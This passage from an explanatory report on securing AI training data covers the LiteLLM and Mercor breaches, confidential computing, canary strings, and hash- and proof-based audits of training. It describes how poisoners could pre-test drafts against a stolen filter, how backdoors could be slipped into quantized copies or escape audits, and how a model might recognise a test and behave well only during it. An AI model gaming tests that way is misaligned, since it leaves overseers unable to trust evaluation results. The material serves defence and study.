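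*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that Google announced in October 2026. Phones now upload encrypted training data, which the server can decrypt only inside secure hardware running a published program. Outsiders can check that the program adds the promised noise. Because the data leaves the phone, users depend on the hardware to keep it secret.

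With all the data in one place, the program can spread each phone's contributions more evenly. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds of training, no phone took part more than three times, while the maximum in the old system was eight. The program needed about half as much noise for the same privacy guarantee as a result. In a test of Google's Android keyboard, an English model trained this way matched the existing one on typing speed and corrections with a third of the privacy loss. The system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

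An organisation can train a model with differential privacy to write text resembling its records, then share this private synthetic data instead of the records. By the post-processing rule, anything trained on the text keeps the original guarantee. A generator trained without differential privacy offers no such guarantee, since it may copy real records into its synthetic ones. Even with differential privacy, the text will contain the generator's mistakes, which the results on private fine-tuning suggest could be a serious problem for medical records. Researchers are still looking for better ways to train the generator. *DP-RFT* (2026), for example, uses private reinforcement learning.

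*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data or having to train at the same time. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner copies part of this model and trains the copy, called an expert, alongside the original. The original stays fixed so that the separately trained experts remain compatible. The owners then share their experts, and a component called a router selects which experts process each token.

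The full model combines the public model with seven experts and has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at once. The team simulated the private datasets with material such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers. The combined model averaged 52.4 on a range of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test with four datasets, it scored 47.8, while an ordinary model trained on all four together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

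An expert can still reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave each model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and generated ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data, 0.7% for the combined model, and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the documents. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

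### Removing data afterwards

Someone may withdraw consent or discover a private record only after training. The sure way to remove the data's effect is to retrain from scratch without it, which takes a great deal of compute for a large model. A developer can reduce that compute by planning ahead. In FlexOlmo, deleting an expert completely removes the influence of its dataset, provided the same text was not in the public data or another expert's. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks. To remove one record, the owner would have to retrain only the expert that used it, on 50 billion tokens instead of the trillion used for the public model.

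An ordinary model has no separate part that can be deleted to remove particular training data. Approximate unlearning instead trains the finished model a little more, for example to make the unwanted text less probable. This can stop the model from reproducing a passage in ordinary use, but it may only suppress the passage without erasing it, as chat training did with the books that Llama 3.1 had memorised.

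To check whether unlearning has worked, the developer should therefore run each prompt many times and also try to recover the text by retraining a copy of the model.

Even perfect unlearning changes only the developer's own copy of a model. It does not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, student models trained on the model's answers, or text the model has already revealed. It also does not remove facts about a person that the model learned from other documents.

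## How do developers keep their training data from leaking?

A thief who copies training data from a developer or one of its suppliers gets all of it, word for word, without having to extract it from a model. Some of the data is personal, such as chats and medical notes, but a rival would probably be more interested in the tasks and example answers written by experts, the rules for grading answers, the data mixture (how much of each source goes into training) and the filter settings.

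Expert-written tasks are valuable because they are expensive to produce. Mercor, a company in San Francisco, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and others to write and grade training tasks for AI developers. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Mercor pays these contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A data mixture may be only a page of numbers, but finding good numbers can take many trial training runs, which a rival with the page could skip. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that competitors find such methods harder to replicate than datasets. Methods are also harder to guard because employees can remember them.

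Leaked filter settings also help poisoners. In the earlier example, an attacker had to plant 25,000 documents for 250 to get past the filter. With a stolen copy of the filter, the attacker can test 25,000 drafts in private and publish only the 250 or so that pass. Writing the drafts takes little effort, while getting text onto 25,000 web pages is slow and likely to attract attention. A developer whose filter leaks should retrain it, though drafts that passed the old version may often pass a similar new one.

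### From a malicious library to Mercor

The best-known breach at a supplier of training data began with LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. Attackers who had compromised Trivy apparently used stolen credentials to take over a LiteLLM maintainer's account. On 24 March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install software. (The Next Web says 27 March, apparently in error.) The malware searched each infected computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers.

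PyPI removed the two versions after about 40 minutes. The Next Web reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month. At that rate, it would have been downloaded about 90,000 times in those 40 minutes, though some of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. Developers who had "pinned" LiteLLM, by specifying exactly which version to install, were not affected.

On 30 March, the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. Mercor then confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes Mercor as the first victim to publicly confirm it was affected. Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP, which they think works with Lapsus$.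 It was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, and Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the gang's claims (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

What the intruders took is less certain. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, Mercor told its experts that the incident had affected their personal information and offered them credit monitoring. The more detailed figures come from the hackers, who listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. A complaint against Mercor gives the same figures but does not independently confirm them. *Mercor Data Breach*, a summary of the case by the law firm Hausfeld, shows that the complaint's figures came from public reporting.

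The hackers' list has no category for customers' training data, although source code and internal messages could reveal a lot about it. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. Nolan describes the claims about customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed reports, and Kannegieter also says it is unclear how much training data or information about methods leaked. The alleged asking price for a copy was $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. If the files did include a large share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would have paid a tiny fraction of what they cost to make.

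Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, The Next Web reported in April, citing Wired. Meta made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. The Next Web's summary also mentions an investigation at Anthropic, but the article itself says only that Anthropic had not commented publicly.

On 1 April, a contractor or customer whose data was allegedly exposed filed a class action in a federal court in California on behalf of more than 40,000 people, accusing Mercor of inadequate security. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists further complaints about how Mercor monitored its contractors, including its use of software that took screenshots.

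Mercor kept growing despite the breach. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor by then. In July, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). If customers rarely leave after a breach, suppliers have less reason to spend money preventing one.

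LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but attackers compromised the new one too. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own systems built, signed and published a version containing malware that steals credentials, according to incident reports from LiteLLM (2026). A digital signature shows who released a file, so it doesn't protect users when an attacker controls the signing system.

### Sales to Chinese developers

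In early December, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two other training-data companies, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a Forbes story, reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed having Chinese clients. He said they brought in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

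According to the article's headline, Mercor is accused of selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. This would be a leak, because the data was made for American customers. Mercor admits only to doing new work for Chinese clients, which is much less serious and is ordinary business, whatever one thinks of it politically. Neither side's word should count for much, because the accusers' companies compete with Mercor and Mercor has an equally strong interest in denying the charge.

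If Mercor's figure of 1% is right, its Chinese sales are about $20 million a year, since it said in July that its annual recurring revenue had reached $2 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, so most of that money must go to other companies. Mercor's share may grow, however, because it plans to open an Asian office next year and wants more clients there, including Chinese model developers (The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

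Information can also pass between clients without anyone copying a file. An expert who has spent months applying one developer's grading rules will probably use what they learned when writing tasks for another. A contract can forbid this, but the first developer would struggle to prove it had happened.

### Meta's own employees

Meta had a leak of its own less than three months after it stopped working with Mercor, though this one did not involve an attacker. In April 2026 it had introduced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, to teach its models how people work on computers. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports, from documents seen by Reuters, that Meta paused the programme on 22 June because anyone at the company could read sensitive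 employee data. The data reportedly included private conversations, transcriptions and information about employees' performance.

Outsiders got into Mercor's systems with stolen credentials. Meta set permissions too broadly, so employees could open the data with their ordinary accounts. Screening staff more carefully or checking software updates would not have prevented Meta's failure.

### What each protection stops

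| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage, accounts and keys for each customer | A login for one customer's project opening the others | Theft from that one project |
| Least-privilege access (people can open only what their work requires) | Company-wide browsing, as at Meta | People who do need the data, and thieves with their credentials |
| Encryption of stored files | Someone who steals a disk or a backup | Anyone who also has the key or a working login |
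| Logging | Nothing directly, but it shows who copied what | Copying too slow or too small to stand out |
| Two-person approval for large exports | One dishonest employee taking a whole dataset | Photographs of a screen, memory, or two people working together |
| Pinned software versions | Automatic installation of a malicious update | A malicious version that someone pins |

Separation between customers matters most at suppliers that serve several competitors. According to Mercor's help pages, cited in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, with a service called Okta controlling access. If one administrator's account can open every customer's workspace, a thief who steals that account's credentials can open them all too. Administrator accounts therefore need to be separated by customer as well,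 and credentials that expire within an hour would give a thief less time to use them.

Logs can leak secrets. Less than a week before the March attack, LiteLLM found that some of its logs could include customers' keys and other credentials in plain text, visible to anyone with access to the logs. Training logs may similarly contain the tasks and answers the developer is trying to protect.

It is hard to stop insiders from leaking data because they need access to it to do their jobs. Scale AI sued Mercor over documents that a former Scale employee still had in a personal Google Drive after moving to Mercor. Gizmodo reports that Mercor replied that it had never accessed the documents and had offered to have them destroyed. Closing an employee's accounts on the last day does not remove copies made earlier, so a company also has to block or record uploads to personal storage. Forbes' *Mercor’s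 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that Mercor fired the lead manager on its Anthropic account for embezzlement. Someone in that position could probably also have taken data.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but a computer has to decrypt the data to train on it, and whoever runs the computer could then read it. Confidential computing uses special processors that keep the data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. Google's private learning system, described in the previous section, depends on such hardware.

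The data's owner needs to know that a distant machine really is a protected one running the agreed program. Attestation provides this evidence:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
2. When the protected program starts, the chip computes a checksum of the program and its settings, called the measurement.
3. The data's owner sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
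4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a new public encryption key, whose private half never leaves the protected program.
5. The owner checks the signature, the random number and whether the measurement matches the program that the owner has reviewed.
6. If everything matches, the owner encrypts the data's key with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected program can use it.

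*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), a benchmark study, found that the method slowed language models by less than 7% on typical requests, mainly because data moving to the graphics processor must be encrypted. Training spread over thousands of chips exchanges far more data, so the slowdown may be larger. Errors are also harder to investigate because engineers cannot read the program's memory.

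A more serious problem is that someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break the protection. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers spent less than $1,000 on a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard. They used it to recover an Intel server's attestation key, which let them forge reports. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent physical attacks, but a dishonest data-centre operator has the physical access needed to carry them out.

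Attestation also shows only which program is running. If the reviewed program includes a malicious version of a library like LiteLLM, the measurement will match and the program can still send the data away. Confidential computing is of little use at a company like Mercor, where people have to read the tasks to write and grade them. It suits a later stage, when a finished dataset is used for training on rented machines.

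### Security levels written for weights

Published security standards for AI concentrate on model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels. The first should withstand amateurs; the second, professional but opportunistic hackers; the third, criminal groups and insiders; the fourth, routine operations by capable states; and the fifth, those states' top-priority operations. Withstanding a gang like Lapsus$ would take about the second or third level.

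Some of RAND's advice on protecting model weights, such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access, also applies to training data. But it is much harder to follow for data, because thousands of outside experts may write it and many employees have to inspect it, whereas only a few programs need to read the weights.

Other defences for weights rely on their size. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its models in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were 10 million bits per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about nine days, which gives the defenders a chance to notice. Copying 10,000 expert-written tasks of 10 kilobytes each would take 80 seconds, and copying a filter's settings would take less than a second. A developer could meet its commitments to protect its weights and still lose its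 most useful data, especially if a supplier holds another copy.

### Secret tests and marker strings

Developers also need to keep test questions out of their training data. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well without the skill the test measures. Tests for bad behaviour have a similar problem, since a model trained on descriptions of a test may recognise it and behave well only during that test.

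As one precaution, test authors put a marker string, a long random code often called a canary, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. The code doesn't stop crawlers from collecting the page, so the precaution works only if developers run the search. The search also misses copies that have lost the code, for example because somebody quoted a question on a forum or software removed the page header that contained it.

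The evidence on whether developers respect these markers is discouraging, though mostly old. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carries such a string. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. In 2024, users reported that an early version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recite the string. This shows that the training data included some text containing the string, but that text could have been a page discussing the string rather than the test itself.

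Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Common Crawl says its crawler obeys these files. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare created new websites whose robots.txt files barred all crawlers, then asked the AI search engine Perplexity about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers about the sites' content, but the company disputed Cloudflare's account. The test concerned pages fetched to answer questions, not training data.

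Keeping a test private works better than asking others to leave it out of their training data, but it makes the results harder to check. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not confirm that it kept the agreement. Similarly, a developer that hides its filters and audit methods from attackers also hides their faults from independent researchers. One compromise is to describe the method and publish some examples, while keeping the other examples secret and replacing them regularly.

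A private test leaks a little each time someone uses it on a commercial model, because the company that runs the model receives the questions. With confidential computing, the tester and the developer could agree on a program and check its attestation, after which the tester would send it the questions and the developer would send it the weights. Neither would see what the other supplied, and both would receive only the score.

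## How can a developer record and prove what a model was trained on?

When a developer discovers a poisoned file, it needs to know who added the file, which models trained on it and what else came from the same source. To answer these questions, the developer needs a record that nobody can change undetected. Forethought considers such a record the best long-term protection against secret loyalties. Customers, authors and regulators also want to know what a model was trained on, but they need more than a record, because the developer could put false information in it.

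### Hashes, signatures and logs

Suppose a dataset has four files. The developer computes a hash of each file, which is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Real hashes usually have 64 characters, but this example uses two-character hashes, 3f, a1, 7c and e8. The developer joins 3f and a1 and hashes the result to get 52, then does the same with 7c and e8 to get b9. Hashing 52 and b9 together gives 0d, a single code for the whole dataset, called the root. This structure of hashes is called a Merkle tree.

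Now someone changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the third file, and the developer computes the hashes again.

| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Third file | 7c | 16 |
| Third and fourth files together | b9 | 4a |
| Whole dataset | 0d | c7 |

Anyone who kept the old root can see that something has changed. The code for the first two files is still 52, so the change must be in the other half. In a dataset of a billion files, about 30 such comparisons would find the altered one.

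The tree also lets the developer show that a file belongs to the dataset without revealing the others. For the original third file, the developer hands over the file and the codes e8 and 52, and the checker recomputes the root. With a billion files, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or one kilobyte.

An intruder who can change a file might also replace the stored root. The developer therefore signs the root with a secret key and records it in an append-only log, where each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An insider who holds the signing key could still rewrite the entire log, so someone outside the company should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

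None of this makes the data safe. If the third file had already been poisoned to say "Sydney" when the developer first hashed it, every later check will pass. A signature shows who approved a file, but that person may have been careless or dishonest. LiteLLM's October malware, for example, had a genuine signature. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that a log's chain of hashes can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the claimed training produced it.

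*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that the log record each source and its licence, the filtering rules, the resulting dataset versions, and who approved any exceptions. Banerjee and Aarne would also record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, because subliminal learning works best between related models.

### Official advice and industry practice

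The main government guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends hashes, a signed append-only record, and signatures that can withstand future quantum computers. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that the developer stop and investigate if the database fails its check at the start of a training run. It suggests that buyers of data or models consider asking suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data.

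This advice suits purchased datasets better than web text, which has no trusted original to compare with. For crawled pages, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. They advise against using such data for now if an organisation cannot check it properly. But a propaganda network can publish the same story on many sites, and much useful text appears on only one site.

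The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues later found that this dilution made little difference to their backdoors, so developers should not rely on it.

Industry has concentrated on signing finished models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a signed list containing the hash of every file in a model. Users recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. The coalition recommends signing as soon as training ends, since an insider could otherwise change the model before its release. More advanced versions would link each model to the models and datasets used to build it. Signed statements are still only claims by the signer, and users have to decide which signers to believe.

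*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for signing models in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the signing format. Signing helps customers of closed models less, because they never receive the weights and so have nothing to check. Much less is publicly known about how leading developers record their training data, but Forethought suspects they do not yet keep a tamper-proof record of all of it.

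For the software in the pipeline, developers can use build attestations, which are signed statements of how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), attestations under the SLSA standard record who built the program, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components. Sigstore, a signing service, enters signatures in a public log, which makes it harder to rewrite them secretly. An attestation would help a developer find every dataset that a compromised tool had processed but, like a signature, would not have exposed LiteLLM's October malware.

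Even a signed model may reach users in an unsigned form. Many people run compressed copies made by third parties, which store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and be sure of getting an identical file. A dishonest third party could therefore add a backdoor during compression, and users could not detect it by checking the original model's signature.

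The problem looks fixable, since Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four of the collections after working out two settings that the publishers had not recorded. A draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force would record hashes of the original model, the compressed copy and the compression tool. But someone with a different computer couldn't work out from the tool's hash how to build an equivalent tool.

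### Checking that the data produced the model

A developer could show an auditor a harmless, correctly signed dataset and a model trained on something else. Repeating the whole training run to check would take as much computation as the original, and small hardware variations would still produce slightly different weights. Keeping a copy of the weights from every step would also be impractical. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained for 100,000 steps, the copies would fill about 1.4 million gigabytes.

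Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check:

1. Before training, the developer hashes all the data to produce a seed, a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The auditor receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and tests whether each checkpoint predicts the examples just before it unusually well. Models briefly memorise recent examples, so a made-up checkpoint tends to fail.
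4. The auditor repeats a few stretches of training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the developer's.

The first step stops a developer from taking a finished model and designing an innocent dataset that seems to lead to it, because changing a single character of the data would change the order of all the examples. The third step needs only 1% of the data. Together, these two steps take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches.

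The team tested the method mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained in 18 stretches. It could detect when a developer had secretly left out as little as 5% of the declared data. Hidden additions are harder to detect because the auditor does not know what text to test for, but large ones cause an unusually big change in the weights. When the team added 5% program code to a single stretch, the change was visible, and repeating the stretch confirmed it.

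An audit could miss a small addition to the training data. An auditor who repeats two of the 18 stretches, chosen at random, has an 11% chance of picking the one with the extra data. Even then, the difference might be too small to notice, since Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 0.1% of one stretch. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect backdoors planted this way. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance.

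*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training step. It computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights before and after each step. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so the developer cannot easily add an unrecorded step. The software also replays a random 1% of steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time.

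If a developer cheats in k steps, the chance that none of them is replayed is 0.99^k, which is 37% for 100 steps and about 1% for 460. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for amounts of data that earlier studies found sufficient for poisoning, but they spread the tampering across the whole run. A developer who put all the tampering into one step would escape detection 99% of the time, though a backdoor trained in a single step might not last.

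The bigger weakness is that the recording software runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it, but a company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat might be able to.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar method to fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do. The auditor draws the steps to repeat only after the company has sealed its records. The tested version does not yet prove that the examples came from the agreed dataset.

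All these methods are meant to catch a developer who lies about the data. If somebody else has poisoned the declared dataset, an honest developer will pass every check.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a dataset with a certain root produced a certain model, while keeping both secret. The proof turns the training calculation into claims that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail if the checker tests it at one of about 2^256 points chosen at random.

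Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of adapter training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a one-month run would take about 83 years on the same hardware.

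The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties its proofs to records of where the data came from, needed 17 to 31 seconds per step of adapter training. An earlier system that proves full training needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model with only 10 million parameters. These times may fall, and a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang is titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

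*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot train on them in advance. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds per proof for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, by adding up the times of separately measured operations. The proof does not show what data the model was trained on, and a backdoored model would pass unless the questions happened to contain the trigger.

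| Method | What the checker sees | Cost | What a dishonest developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed dataset record | Hashes, or the data | Very low | Training on different data |
| Choi and colleagues | Data, weights and code | 1.3% of training, plus repeated stretches | A little extra data in a few stretches |
| Liu and Sharma | A record of fingerprints | Up to 19% more training time | Tampering in very few steps, or in many if it defeats the recording software |
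| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | The proof | About 1,000 times the training step | Harmful content in the data or the original model |
| Liang and colleagues | Test questions and a score | About 1 to 2 minutes per test, after a one-off commitment | The training data, and any behaviour the test misses |

### Disclosure laws and trade secrets

Some developers keep their data secret to avoid copyright lawsuits, which is a worse reason than protecting privacy, methods or filters. If a developer published the hash of every document, anyone with a copy of a document could check whether it was in the dataset. Many developers would not want this, though authors would welcome it.

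The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers give the amount of data in broad bands, name large public datasets, and list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content, though smaller companies may list fewer. Anthropic's figure of "more than 10 trillion tokens" is the template's highest band for text. For licensed private data, developers need to say little beyond whether they have such licences and what type of data the licences cover.

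The Act's preamble says the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. Developers can therefore withhold the exact data mixture, the filter settings and the list of documents. They must give regulators more detail on request, including where the data came from and how they selected it, and regulators must keep this confidential.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the approximate size, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and how they cleaned it. The law has no explicit exception for trade secrets, but the term "high-level" gives developers a lot of discretion over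 how much detail to publish. xAI challenged the law in court in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets.

Neither law requires hashes or proofs, so the public has to trust the summaries. Even an accurate summary would not reveal 250 poisoned documents.

The AI Act mentions data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Their makers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but that requirement doesn't mention poisoning.

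Cryptographic proofs could give outsiders better evidence without exposing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and model weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the data and weights without seeing either. ZkAudit takes more than five minutes per training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, so it is far from usable on a large language model.

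A simpler proof could show that a document is absent from the dataset. The developer builds the tree from a sorted list of hashes. If the document's hash is 90 and the list has 7c next to a1, the document is not in the dataset. Someone would first have to check that the list was properly sorted and that the developer had trained on that dataset.

A confidential auditor could do this today. The auditor would compare the public summary with the data, repeat parts of the training and publish only the conclusions. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this work on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust, so that the data never leaves them, and confidential computing could add protection. The public would have to trust the auditor, but an auditor can also answer questions that can't be settled by comparing hashes. For example, an author who asks whether a book was used will also want to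 know about near-copies. Comparing hashes would miss those, because changing one comma gives the book a different hash.
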